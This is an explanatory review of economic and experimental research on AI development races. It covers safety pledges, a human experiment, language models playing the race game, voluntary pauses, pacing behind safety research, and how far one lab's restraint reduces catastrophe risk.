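If matching an unsafe rival isn't enough when the prize is close, a safe developer needs some way to slow the rival down. In the incentives paper, Han and colleagues let safe players do this by giving up some of their own speed. In practice, a company might report a rival's misconduct or refuse to collaborate with it. Punishment reduces unsafe play in the middle range of risk, where such play is harmful, and it can work even if it slows the punisher as much as the offender. But if it slows the punisher little and the offender a lot, it also suppresses unsafe play at low risk, which Han and colleagues count as over-regulation. Rewarding safe rivals avoids that problem but usually reduces harmful unsafe play less.

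A regulator would have to know how risky a technology is to punish only where it is useful, and nobody knows this early on. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) propose letting developers choose whether to expose themselves to punishment. Before the race, each developer can offer to pledge safety, and the pledge takes effect only if both agree. A developer who then breaks the pledge is punished. One who refuses to pledge can act unsafely without penalty, but a rival who was willing to pledge then acts unsafely too, so refusing gives no speed advantage over that rival.

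When the risk is low, most players end up refusing the pledge and acting unsafely. In the lower part of the middle range, most make the pledge, keep it and punish those who break it. At higher risks, most act safely without pledging. The scheme's main attraction is that this happens without anyone having to measure the risk in advance.

The sanction has to be strong enough to change who wins. Suppose it cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If punishing slows the honest player from 1 to 0.7, the honest player can overtake the cheat. If punishing slows the honest player from 1 to 0, the cheat keeps moving, and some players who pledge and then cheat survive in the population. An outside institution can punish cheats instead, with similar results, but halving its penalty makes the scheme less effective in the middle range.

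These results concern enforceable agreements and provide little support for promises alone. A company policy that applied only while rivals followed similar rules would be conditional, like the pledge, but would carry no penalty for breaking it. The model also assumes that someone notices a breach by the next round and can slow the offender immediately. A regulator that took years to investigate would be of little use in a short race. The scheme deliberately leaves unsafe play unpunished when the risk is low, so its value depends on the assumption that such play harms nobody outside the race.

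### What people did

These models show what happens if players copy success, but not whether people do. Elias Fernández Domingos and Han tested this in an online experiment, published in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people and included 338 of them in the main analysis. Each participant played a technology company racing against one other participant.

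Each round used the payoffs in the first table above. A safe choice moved a player 1 step, and an unsafe choice moved them 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so players didn't know which round would be the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. Winners and tied players could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for a player who had been unsafe in every round, and proportionally lower for one who had sometimes been safe.

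The researchers preregistered two main predictions: that people would choose to be unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that their attitude to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would affect how often they chose to be unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, participants were unsafe 55.8 percent of the time in the 60 percent group and 56.4 percent in the 90 percent group, and their gambling choices did not predict how often they were unsafe.

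The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after the first results differed from their model's predictions. Its members acted unsafely 64 percent of the time. A simple comparison with the other groups gives p-values just under 0.05, but the difference is no longer significant once the analysis controls for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups also differed in ways unrelated to the game, since the researchers ran them at different times and South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group but only 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

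The lack of response to risk is a problem for the theory. At its standard settings, the paper's evolutionary model predicts almost entirely unsafe play at a maximum risk of 10 or 60 percent and almost entirely safe play at 90 percent. The model matched the human averages only when its simulated players were made much less sensitive to payoffs. A simulated player almost always copies someone who earned 20 points more at the standard settings, but does so about 55 percent of the time at the best-fitting settings.

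The researchers found no support for their predictions, so they looked for other patterns. They estimated how a player's next choice depended on the rival's last move and on who was ahead. In the table below, a positive number means that unsafe play becomes more likely. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least that far from zero if there were no effect.

| Statistical model | Rival was unsafe in the last round | Player is one step further ahead |
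|---|---|---|
| Without the player's first-round choice | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | −0.238 (p = 0.113) |
| With the player's first-round choice | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |
| Pre-registered type of model | 0.282 (p = 0.057) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |

The response to the rival is the clearer finding. A coefficient of 0.607 multiplies the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.8, so an unsafe move by the rival would raise a player's chance of choosing unsafely from 50 percent to about 65 percent. In the pre-registered type of model, which gives each pair its own baseline, the chance would rise only to about 57 percent, and the effect narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

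The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The estimates in the table apply after a round in which both players were safe, and only one of them is significant. If the player was unsafe in the last round and the rival was safe, the second model's estimate is about +0.17 instead of −0.296, so players who were ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe. The effect of position is also slightly positive in simpler versions that estimate it once for all situations.

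Unsafe moves are longer, so people inclined to be unsafe tend to end up in front, which could hide a real tendency for people who are behind to take risks. Controlling for the first-round choice partly corrects for this and makes the estimate more negative. But the researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed. They also warn that the estimates are associations, not causal effects, although the paper's title uses the causal word "drives".

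### From participants to companies

Every participant in the experiment had a rival, so no statistical analysis of the results can show that competition makes people less safe. Someone developing AI alone might also skip precautions to save their cost. The researchers acknowledge that they held competition constant, yet they recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure. To test that recommendation, they would need a group that played for the same rewards without an opponent.

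The stakes were also tiny. The prize of 100 points was worth £2, and being unsafe earned less than 3 pence extra per round. Some participants may have been unsafe out of curiosity or boredom, which would also help explain why a higher risk made no difference. A company has billions of dollars and its reputation at stake, has a board and a legal department, and takes months over decisions that participants had to make within two minutes.

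The danger in the experiment was also private. A reckless participant could lose only their own earnings, and a participant who lost the race faced no danger. Under these rules, staying half a step behind a reckless rival can be the best strategy when the risk is high. Staying behind wouldn't protect anyone from an AI disaster that spread beyond the company responsible. Real developers pass some of the danger on to others, which gives them more reason to be reckless than the participants had, but they also have far more to lose. We can't tell which difference matters more, so we can't use the 56 percent rate of unsafe play to estimate how often companies cut corners.

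People in the experiment did seem to respond to a rival's unsafe move with one of their own, which supports one mechanism the models depend on. If companies behave similarly, a developer should be more likely to drop a safeguard soon after a competitor has dropped a comparable one. Even that pattern wouldn't show that one company was reacting to the other, since both might have learned that the safeguard didn't work.

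### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports on seven language models, each playing the two-player race against a copy of itself. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, Google's Gemini-3-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The comparison with people uses data from the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, who are both among the paper's authors.

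Over the first five rounds, people played unsafely 56 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. The next table shows how the rate of unsafe play varied with the maximum risk, for people and for the five models with published figures. Each figure for a language model comes from only ten races.

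| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model's prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People, after the first round | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The Gemini models played more safely as the risk rose, as the researchers had expected people to do. Claude Opus 5 was the most extreme, playing unsafe almost all the time at a 10 percent risk and safe almost all the time at 90 percent. At those two levels, its play was closer to the evolutionary prediction than people's was.

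GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but apparently for different reasons. When Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next move from five facts about the race, the rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. It accounted for 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, although that model was unsafe much less often than people. A simulation that reproduced the human average could therefore still wrongly predict what happens when a rival makes an unsafe move.

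People also varied much more than the models did. The researchers sorted every player's first five rounds into eleven common patterns, and all eleven occurred among the human participants. Two patterns covered every Claude Opus 5 player and 93 percent of the Claude Sonnet 5 players, and both began with a round in which the two sides were safe. Some of this difference is to be expected when comparing hundreds of different people with many copies of the same model.

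It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in a separate small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models in the comparison, some of which would probably do much better. The words "safe" and "unsafe" may also have influenced models trained to be cautious, regardless of the payoffs.

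Experiments with more players did little to settle the dispute over whether crowding is dangerous. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe between 84 and 87 percent of the time, whatever the number of players. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so even a steady trend would have been hard to interpret.

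Instructions had a far larger effect than the number of players. Pham and colleagues told some models that they were playing an executive who was very averse to risk, or very tolerant of it. Changing the description from most cautious to boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured taste for risk had almost no relation to unsafe play. If a company let AI agents make some of its development decisions, how they weighed speed against safety could depend heavily on a sentence or two in their instructions. The human experiment would then be a poor guide to their behavior.

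## When a voluntary pause can hold

In the short repeated race, retaliation failed because a safe developer could never overcome its unsafe rival's head start. Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result in *Racing to Ruin*, where the race has no finish line and the danger ends once both firms stop. Whether they stop depends on how quickly each learns what the other has done and on what each believes about the other.

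### Why firms that can see each other stop

In the model, two firms develop technology at full speed until they choose to stop, and they cannot restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The risk of disaster depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. If both firms stop before a disaster, they keep earning profits from the technology they have already built.

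If a firm's rival has already stopped, developing a little longer raises all of the firm's future profits by some percentage but also carries some risk of losing them all. If another month would raise profits by 2 percent and carry a 1 percent chance of losing them all, the firm should continue. If that chance were 3 percent, it should stop.

In symbols, let π(x, y) be the profit of a firm with technology x whose rival has technology y, and let λ(t) be the hazard when the leading technology is at level t. The threshold is the first t at which

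∂ log π(x, y)/∂x ≤ λ(t), where x and y both equal t.

The left side is the proportional gain in profit from a firm's own progress when the two firms are level and the rival makes no progress.

Suppose both firms are still developing when they reach this threshold. If A stops, B sees it immediately and, facing a rival that is standing still, stops too. A can therefore end the race and keep its current profits by stopping. If A continues, the best it can hope for is that B stands still, and even then the extra profit would no longer justify the risk. So A stops, and B reasons the same way. The technology does not pass the threshold in any equilibrium, even though the firms have no agreement and nobody punishes them for continuing. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument also works for more than two firms.

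The threshold exists only if the hazard eventually catches up with the growth in profits. Otherwise, the argument sets no limit on how far the firms go. The threshold may also be far from safe. In one of the paper's examples, the firms compete for market share, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and rises as they advance. With moderate rivalry, the threshold is at a technology level of about 3.5, where the hazard is 0.8. The firms would earn the most if both stopped at about 1.0, where the hazard is 0.3, but they go further because a firm that stopped there alone would fall behind. The leading technology reaches at least 1.9 in every equilibrium, so the firms take more risk than is good for them jointly, even without counting the harm to the public.

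The firms also don't have to stop at the same time. In some equilibria, one stops early and the other continues but still stops before the threshold. So a company that kept developing after its competitor stopped would not refute the model.

### Slow news

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that when one firm stops, its rival learns of it only after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped loses profits to the rival, which is still advancing, and the danger continues. A rival that has heard nothing can't tell whether the first firm is still developing or has stopped and the news is late.

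In the main example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of α = 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of β = 0.25. The hazard is λ = 1 and the discount rate is r = 0.1. The danger is already high enough that each firm would stop immediately if it knew the other would too. Per unit of current profit, an immediate joint stop is worth 10 to each firm, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping without the rival ever finding out is worth only 0.74.

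Racing forever becomes self-enforcing when news arrives at a rate below

rα/(λ − α + β).

Here that rate is 1/15, or an average delay of 15 units of time. If the race continues, disaster arrives after an average of one unit, so the rival has only a 1 in 16 chance of hearing about the stop first. In this example, then, slow news alone can sustain an endless race only if firms would rarely hear about a rival's stop before a disaster. Even then, stopping together is also an equilibrium. In the formula, a higher hazard lets firms tolerate slower news, because it reduces the value of racing more than the value of stopping.

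When news travels faster than this, every equilibrium in the example ends with both firms stopping, but neither wants to stop first. The firm that stops second gains a small lead before it learns that the other has stopped. Each firm may therefore keep going for a while, waiting for the other to stop. The expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion as the news delay gets shorter.

The delay that a pause can tolerate may shrink over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries whose stocks of computer chips keep growing. In its illustrative numbers, a follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to reach the paused leader's level, but one that resumed two years later would need less than six months.

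### Doubt about the rival

Fudenberg and Koh then drop the assumption that each firm is sure its rival is rational, and allow for the possibility that the rival is a "crazy" type that never stops. A company that believed there was no danger would behave the same way without being irrational, so the model also covers honest disagreement about risk.

Rational firms can stop together at a date both expect, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. The two ways require different amounts of trust, meaning the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

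In the same example, with an average news delay of two units, both firms are expected to stop now, but a firm could keep going until it confirms that its rival has stopped. Waiting for confirmation is worth 5.45 if the rival is rational, compared with 10 for stopping on time, and 1.18 if the rival is crazy, compared with 0.74. Waiting therefore lowers the firm's payoff by 4.55 against a rational rival and raises it by 0.44 against a crazy one, so stopping on time is better once trust exceeds 8.7 percent.

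Stopping first takes more trust. It is worth 3.24 if the rival is rational and 0.74 if it is crazy, while racing forever is worth 1.18 either way, so stopping first is better only when trust exceeds 17.4 percent. The two thresholds divide levels of trust into three zones.

| Chance that the rival is rational | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | No firm ever stops |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Rational firms may stop immediately or race forever |
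| Above 17.4% | Rational firms may still race forever, but the chance is limited and falls as trust rises |

In the top zone, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 4.4 percent when trust is 50 percent. These figures depend on the extreme danger in the example, which makes a joint stop worth more than eight times as much as racing. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, no firm would ever stop unless trust were above about 38 percent.

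Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival will follow sooner, but it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for confirmation, which undermines a plan to stop together. If trust is 10 percent and the average delay is two units, the firms can stop together. If the delay falls to one unit, each firm would rather wait for proof, neither trusts the other enough to stop first, and they race until disaster strikes. If it falls to half a unit, stopping first becomes worthwhile and endless racing is no longer certain, but two rational firms still have up to a 59 percent chance of never stopping.

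This complicates the usual argument that monitoring should come before a pause. If companies barely trust each other, a modest improvement in monitoring could give each one a reason to wait for the others to pause first. But this problem arises only when trust is low. In this example, a firm that thought its rival was at least 20 percent likely to be rational would be willing to pause first at any of the three delays.

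### When the danger outlasts development

All of these results depend on a stop putting an end to the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a technology that remains dangerous after development ends. A firm then faces the existing hazard whether or not it stops, so it weighs its profit growth only against the additional hazard from going further. It stops when the growth in profits falls to

λ′(t)/(r + λ(t)),

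where λ′(t) is the rate at which the hazard rises as the technology advances. Suppose r is 0.1 and λ′ is 0.02. If the existing hazard is 0.1, the right side is 0.10, and a firm whose profits would grow at a rate of 0.08 stops. If the existing hazard is 0.3, the right side is only 0.05, and the same firm continues. A firm that expects to lose everything soon has little left to protect. Under these conditions, a uniformly higher hazard prolongs the race, whereas it shortens the race when stopping ends the danger.

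The argument that no equilibrium passes the threshold also requires that stopping be permanent. It would fail if firms could restart, because a firm could then threaten to resume. Fudenberg and Koh say such threats could sustain a race beyond the threshold, but could also support an efficient stop well before it.

### Pacing behind safety research

In September 2026, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier" so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when profit-seeking firms would do this without government intervention. In their model, firms can restart development after a pause and existing systems stay dangerous until safety research catches up, but firms have a reason to wait because that research advances at a steady rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is danger only while the leading system is ahead of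 what safety research can handle.

Suppose two firms are level and at the limit of what safety research can handle. At top speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of β. If both race, each firm's profits grow at α − β. If both slow to the pace of safety research, which is a fraction g of top speed, each firm's profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no hazard.

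A stream of profits that starts at 1 and grows at a rate n is worth 1/(r − n) at a discount rate of r. A constant hazard λ works like additional discounting, because it is a continuing chance that the profits will end. The values of the two options are therefore

pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))

racing: 1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much when its denominator is no larger, that is, when

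λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The left side is the danger that firms avoid by pacing, and the right side is the profit growth they give up. The discount rate drops out. With g = 0.5, α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, profits grow at 10 percent a year if both firms race and 5 percent if both pace, so both are better off pacing if the hazard from racing is at least 5 percent a year.

This condition compares two outcomes for the pair but doesn't guarantee that the firms will reach the better one. With a constant hazard, pacing also happens to become an equilibrium at 5 percent, but racing remains one until the hazard passes (1 − g)α, which is 15 percent here. A firm whose rival will race regardless can't choose joint pacing. If it slows down while it is in front, it gives up 15 of the 30 points of growth from its own progress, and its rival's progress hurts it as before. In return, it avoids the hazard, but only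 until the rival overtakes it. Slowing down even briefly is worthwhile only when the hazard exceeds the growth it gives up.

| Hazard from racing | Which both firms prefer | Which is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing | Racing |
| 5% to 15% | Pacing, except that they are indifferent at exactly 5% | Racing and pacing |
| Above 15% | Pacing | Pacing |

Below 5 percent, firms don't pace because racing is more profitable, not because they distrust each other. Each firm can secure at least the racing payoff whatever its rival does, so no threat can make it slow down. Between 5 and 15 percent, the firms have a coordination problem that a simple rule could solve: both pace until either one speeds up, and then both race forever. The threat is credible because racing is itself an equilibrium. When the hazard varies with the distance from safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an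 "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

The table covers two patterns of play, and firms may find others. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing is the only possible outcome at low hazard if firms discount the future heavily enough, but with these numbers that would take a discount rate of at least 125 percent a year. At lower rates, their result rules out permanent pacing but not every temporary slowdown. They also find that firms can sometimes earn more by taking turns moving ahead of safety research than by pacing, so the arrangement firms prefer need not be the safest.

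A pause that firms would have kept if they had started early may fail if they start late, because once they are ahead of safety research, pausing means giving up growth while the danger continues. With a hazard of 8 percent and a discount rate of 15 percent, the paper's formulas imply that firms that are level with each other will pause if safety research can catch up within about 2.3 years, and race if it would take longer.

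### Capabilities hidden until deployment

Firms in the basic model see each other's progress immediately, but real companies keep their newest systems private for a time. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals see a capability only when it is deployed, and by then a firm that secretly sped up has built a lead. They can start racing in response but cannot close the gap.

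Pacing still fails with any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and it can hold with any lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. In between, when the hazard has a ceiling below the upper cutoff, pacing can hold only if the lag is short enough. The table applies the paper's formulas to the same example, with a discount rate of 15 percent.

| Hazard per year | Longest wait for safety research that level firms will accept | Longest deployment lag at which pacing can hold |
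|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.9 years | 1.0 years |
| 8% | 2.3 years | 3.1 years |
| 10% | 3.2 years | 5.8 years |

Secrecy is therefore most damaging when the danger is barely high enough to justify pacing. At a hazard of 5.5 percent, a lag of more than about six months is too long. At 10 percent, the secret lead is worth less because a disaster is more likely to cut it short.

With any lag, racing is also an equilibrium at every hazard, even above 15 percent, although Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker definition of equilibrium in this version. They suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by admitting an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. This advice is compatible with the finding that faster detection can undermine a joint stop, because that finding concerns a firm that wants proof before it stops, and faster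 detection in this model exposes a firm that has secretly sped up. The model of hidden capabilities also assumes that both firms are rational and know it.

In the model, undeployed systems cause no harm and earn no profit. But companies already use unreleased systems internally, where the systems could cause harm or speed up further research. If unreleased systems can cause a disaster, a company that appears to be holding back may be creating danger that its rivals can't see.

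### More danger and more restraint elsewhere

Other models also predict a shift from racing to restraint as danger rises. The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give the cutoffs for two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, where a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. At the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty they plot, a mutual pause becomes stable when a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and racing stops being stable when it is about 8.9 times as bad. Between those values, both racing and a mutual pause are stable.

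The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* has a similar range, even though a reckless player endangers only itself. If players must choose between always being safe and always being unsafe, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe when the maximum risk is below 51.5 percent, and for both to be safe when it is above 92.1 percent. Between those levels, either outcome is an equilibrium. However, the participants hardly responded to the risk, so people may not behave as the mathematics predicts. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a game about geopolitical competition could create conditions for cooperation.

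### A shared catastrophe that doesn't deter

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that the size of a catastrophe has no effect on the decision to race. The paper, which first appeared in December 2025, models two players that can each deploy AGI first. The leader pays a development cost and gets most or all of the prize if the system is safe. If it isn't, both suffer the same catastrophe.

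Suppose the prize is worth 40 and goes entirely to the leader, deployment costs 10, and the system has a 90 percent chance of being safe. The numbers are invented, but the payoffs follow Tan's formulas.

| | Catastrophe costs each player 500 | Catastrophe costs each player 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −24 | −74 |
| Let the rival deploy | −50 | −100 |
| Advantage of deploying first | 26 | 26 |

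Doubling the cost of a catastrophe makes both rows worse by 50 and leaves the difference between them unchanged. A player deploys whenever the prize is worth more than about 11, where the expected prize covers the cost of deployment. But deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than about 67, or 122 when the catastrophe costs 1,000. Tan calls the range between these points the "suicide region". It widens as the catastrophe gets worse, because only its upper end rises.

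Tan points out that the race between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of existential risk. That fits the theory, but it also fits Fudenberg and Koh's models if the developers thought the hazard was low or didn't trust each other to stop.

Tan's conclusion differs from Fudenberg and Koh's because their models differ in what happens when a player holds back. In Tan's comparison, the rival then deploys an equally dangerous system, so waiting doesn't reduce the chance of catastrophe. The table has no row in which neither player deploys. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can lead its rival to stop, which ends the danger. The shared catastrophe can't explain the disagreement, because a disaster ruins both firms in all of the models.

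Adding that possibility to the example reverses Tan's result. If one player waits, the other now also waits with probability q, and both then get 0. When the catastrophe costs 500, waiting is worth −50(1 − q), which is better than deploying if q is above 52 percent. When it costs 1,000, the threshold falls to 26 percent. A worse catastrophe now makes waiting easier to justify, because waiting has some chance of preventing it.

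Tan anticipates part of this objection. In a model by researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, high danger does allow cooperation. Tan says that model describes choices made before a race begins, whereas in his own the rival accelerates by default. But the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models are also already racing when they decide to stop or slow down. The outcome depends on whether the rival would respond. Tan's comparison with nuclear war supports this reading. In his nuclear formula, a more destructive war does deter an attack, because a state can preserve the peace by not striking first. He also accepts that a leader would put safety first if monitoring showed that its rival was still far from being able to deploy.

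Tan's assumption is more realistic when there are many developers or when a rival is certain to deploy soon. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms in a crowded industry race at an expected loss because one firm's exit barely reduces the danger from the others. In both cases, Tan proposes changing the payoffs, either by making the leader deposit a large sum that it loses if it deploys without a safety certificate, or by guaranteeing the follower a share of the prize. He expects a limited AI disaster to change little unless it leads to such measures.

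Fear of catastrophe can even speed up a race if a developer thinks it is safer than its rival. Suppose a developer believes that its own system has a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has an 85 percent chance. If the catastrophe costs 500, letting the rival deploy is now worth −75, so the advantage of deploying first rises from 26 to 51. If it costs 1,000, the advantage is 76. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium".

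The possibility that both players wait weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. If a catastrophe means a loss of 500, the player now needs a 68 percent chance that its rival will also wait, and this falls to 51 percent if the loss is 1,000. The required chance never falls below one third, however large the loss. A developer that is confident in its own safety work therefore needs more assurance that its rivals will pause than a less confident developer does, even if both fear a catastrophe equally.

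## What one developer's restraint achieves

In Fudenberg and Koh's games, a firm that stops can lead its rival to stop as well. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, calculates how much a lab reduces risk by slowing down when its rivals adjust their speed but don't copy it. In Gan's model, a lab that almost halts its research reduces risk about a quarter as much as the same limit would if it applied to every lab.

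The model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research and keeps that share throughout. It devotes another 5 percent to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A lab that puts half of its computing power into capability research completes the period in 18 months.

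Danger comes from using a capable model and from training a stronger one whose properties are still unknown. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers, and a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by almost two thirds. A lab that slows down therefore reaches each level with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer exposed to the danger at that level. When labs put half their computing power into research, the benefit of the added knowledge is about four times as large as the harm from the longer exposure.

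A disaster at any lab ruins all of them. If there is no disaster, each lab keeps its basic value as a company, and one also wins a commercial prize. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by 2.5, so a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize.

### The hurdle for one more month

Gan's "hurdle" is the fall in danger needed for a lab to accept one more month of delay. Suppose N labs are tied, and the industry's cumulative hazard (the hazard added up over the whole period) would fall by V if they all took a month longer. If only one lab takes the extra month, the cumulative hazard falls by V/N. That lab's expected payoff rises by a proportion of about V/N, because the lab is more likely to survive to collect it.

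Waiting also costs the lab something. Its profits come a month later, which costs it the monthly discount rate, r. Its chance of winning the prize falls from 1/N by about κ(N − 1)/N², where κ measures how strongly the odds depend on a month's lead. That cuts its expected prize by a fraction κ(N − 1)/N. If the prize makes up a share π of everything the lab expects to earn, its payoff falls by π times that fraction. The lab therefore waits if

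V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The baseline has three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, a κ of 7.5 percent a month and a π of one half. A month of delay reduces a lab's payoff by 0.25 percent because profits arrive later and by 2.5 percent because its odds worsen. Since a lab that waits alone gets a third of V, V must be at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent, for waiting to be worthwhile. Gan divides this total into 0.25 percentage points for discounting, 0.50 for the hazard externality and 7.5 for the contest over the prize.

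A common rule makes all the labs wait at the same time, so no lab's odds change. The hazard falls by the full V, and the labs lose only the 0.25 percent from later profits. The hurdle for a racing lab is 33 times as high. Gan sets the common rule at the pace that maximizes the labs' joint payoff, so even this pace doesn't account for the harm to everyone else.

| | Research share | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
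|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that can delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Labs in the model double their computing power every six months whatever they do, so after 69 months they have about 2,900 times as much as at the start. Even a research share of 0.06 percent is then more computing power than they had in total when they began. OpenAI's computing power has grown at the model's rate, quadrupling in both 2024 and 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). But labs probably would not keep buying chips at that rate for almost six years while using hardly any of them for research.

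The last row may be more realistic than the 69-month figure. If a government could hold its labs back for only a year before a foreign rival caught up, a common rule would deliver about 40 percent of its full benefit.

Gan attributes most of the racing to the contest, because removing it closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. But this figure depends on which cause one removes first. If each lab counted all the hazard from its own research but still competed for the prize, research would fall to 3.1 percent and the chance of catastrophe to 33 percent. Removing the contest after that would close only 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab loses 2.5 percent a month from worse odds, and this becomes 7.5 percent in the hurdle only because the lab gets a third of the benefit of waiting.

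### One lab slows down

If one of the three labs cuts its research to the common rule's share of 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. The same limit on all three would lower it to 6 percent, so one lab's restraint achieves 27 percent of the common rule's benefit. Milder limits give similar proportions.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if the limit bound all three | Share of the common rule's benefit |
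|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Most of the benefit comes from the restrained lab's own systems. If its rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe under the model's formulas would be about 61 percent, so their slowing down contributes only about 4 of the 18 points. The rivals slow down because they have more to lose. With one competitor nearly out of the contest, each rival has close to an even chance of winning the prize and would lose about 25 percent more in a catastrophe than before.

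This response depends on the size of the prize, which in the baseline is three times a lab's basic value. The same formulas imply that if the prize were worth less than that basic value, the two rivals would speed up when the third lab withdrew.

A lab that slows down alone ends up worse off. If each lab's expected payoff from racing is 100, the paper's payoff formula gives about 79 to a lab that slows to 0.06 percent alone and about 210 to each of its rivals. If all three slow down, each gets about 330. But a lab that went back to 50 percent while the other two kept to the slow pace would get about 470. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so a voluntary pledge to keep to the slow pace would fail.

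Partial restraint reduces the lab's expected payoff much less. Cutting research to 10 percent lowers that payoff by only a percent or two and still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 7 percentage points. A lab that cared even slightly about the public's losses might accept that trade.

Labs in Gan's model fix their research shares for the whole period, so they cannot threaten to resume racing, the threat that sustains pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. The model may therefore understate how well voluntary restraint would work among companies that watch each other closely.

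At least one company seems to share Gan's view of acting alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's share offering documents that the company will not pace its development unless the whole industry does (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). This is weak evidence for the model, because a company that simply preferred to go fast would take the same position.

### Why safety spending speeds up the race

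In the model, if a regulator made every lab double its safety research from 5 to 10 percent of its computing power, labs would raise their capability research from 50 to 59 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 67.5 percent. If the regulator required 25 percent for safety, labs would put the remaining 75 percent into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 53.6 percent. Combining that safety requirement with a common rule on capability research would lower the chance to 4.1 percent.

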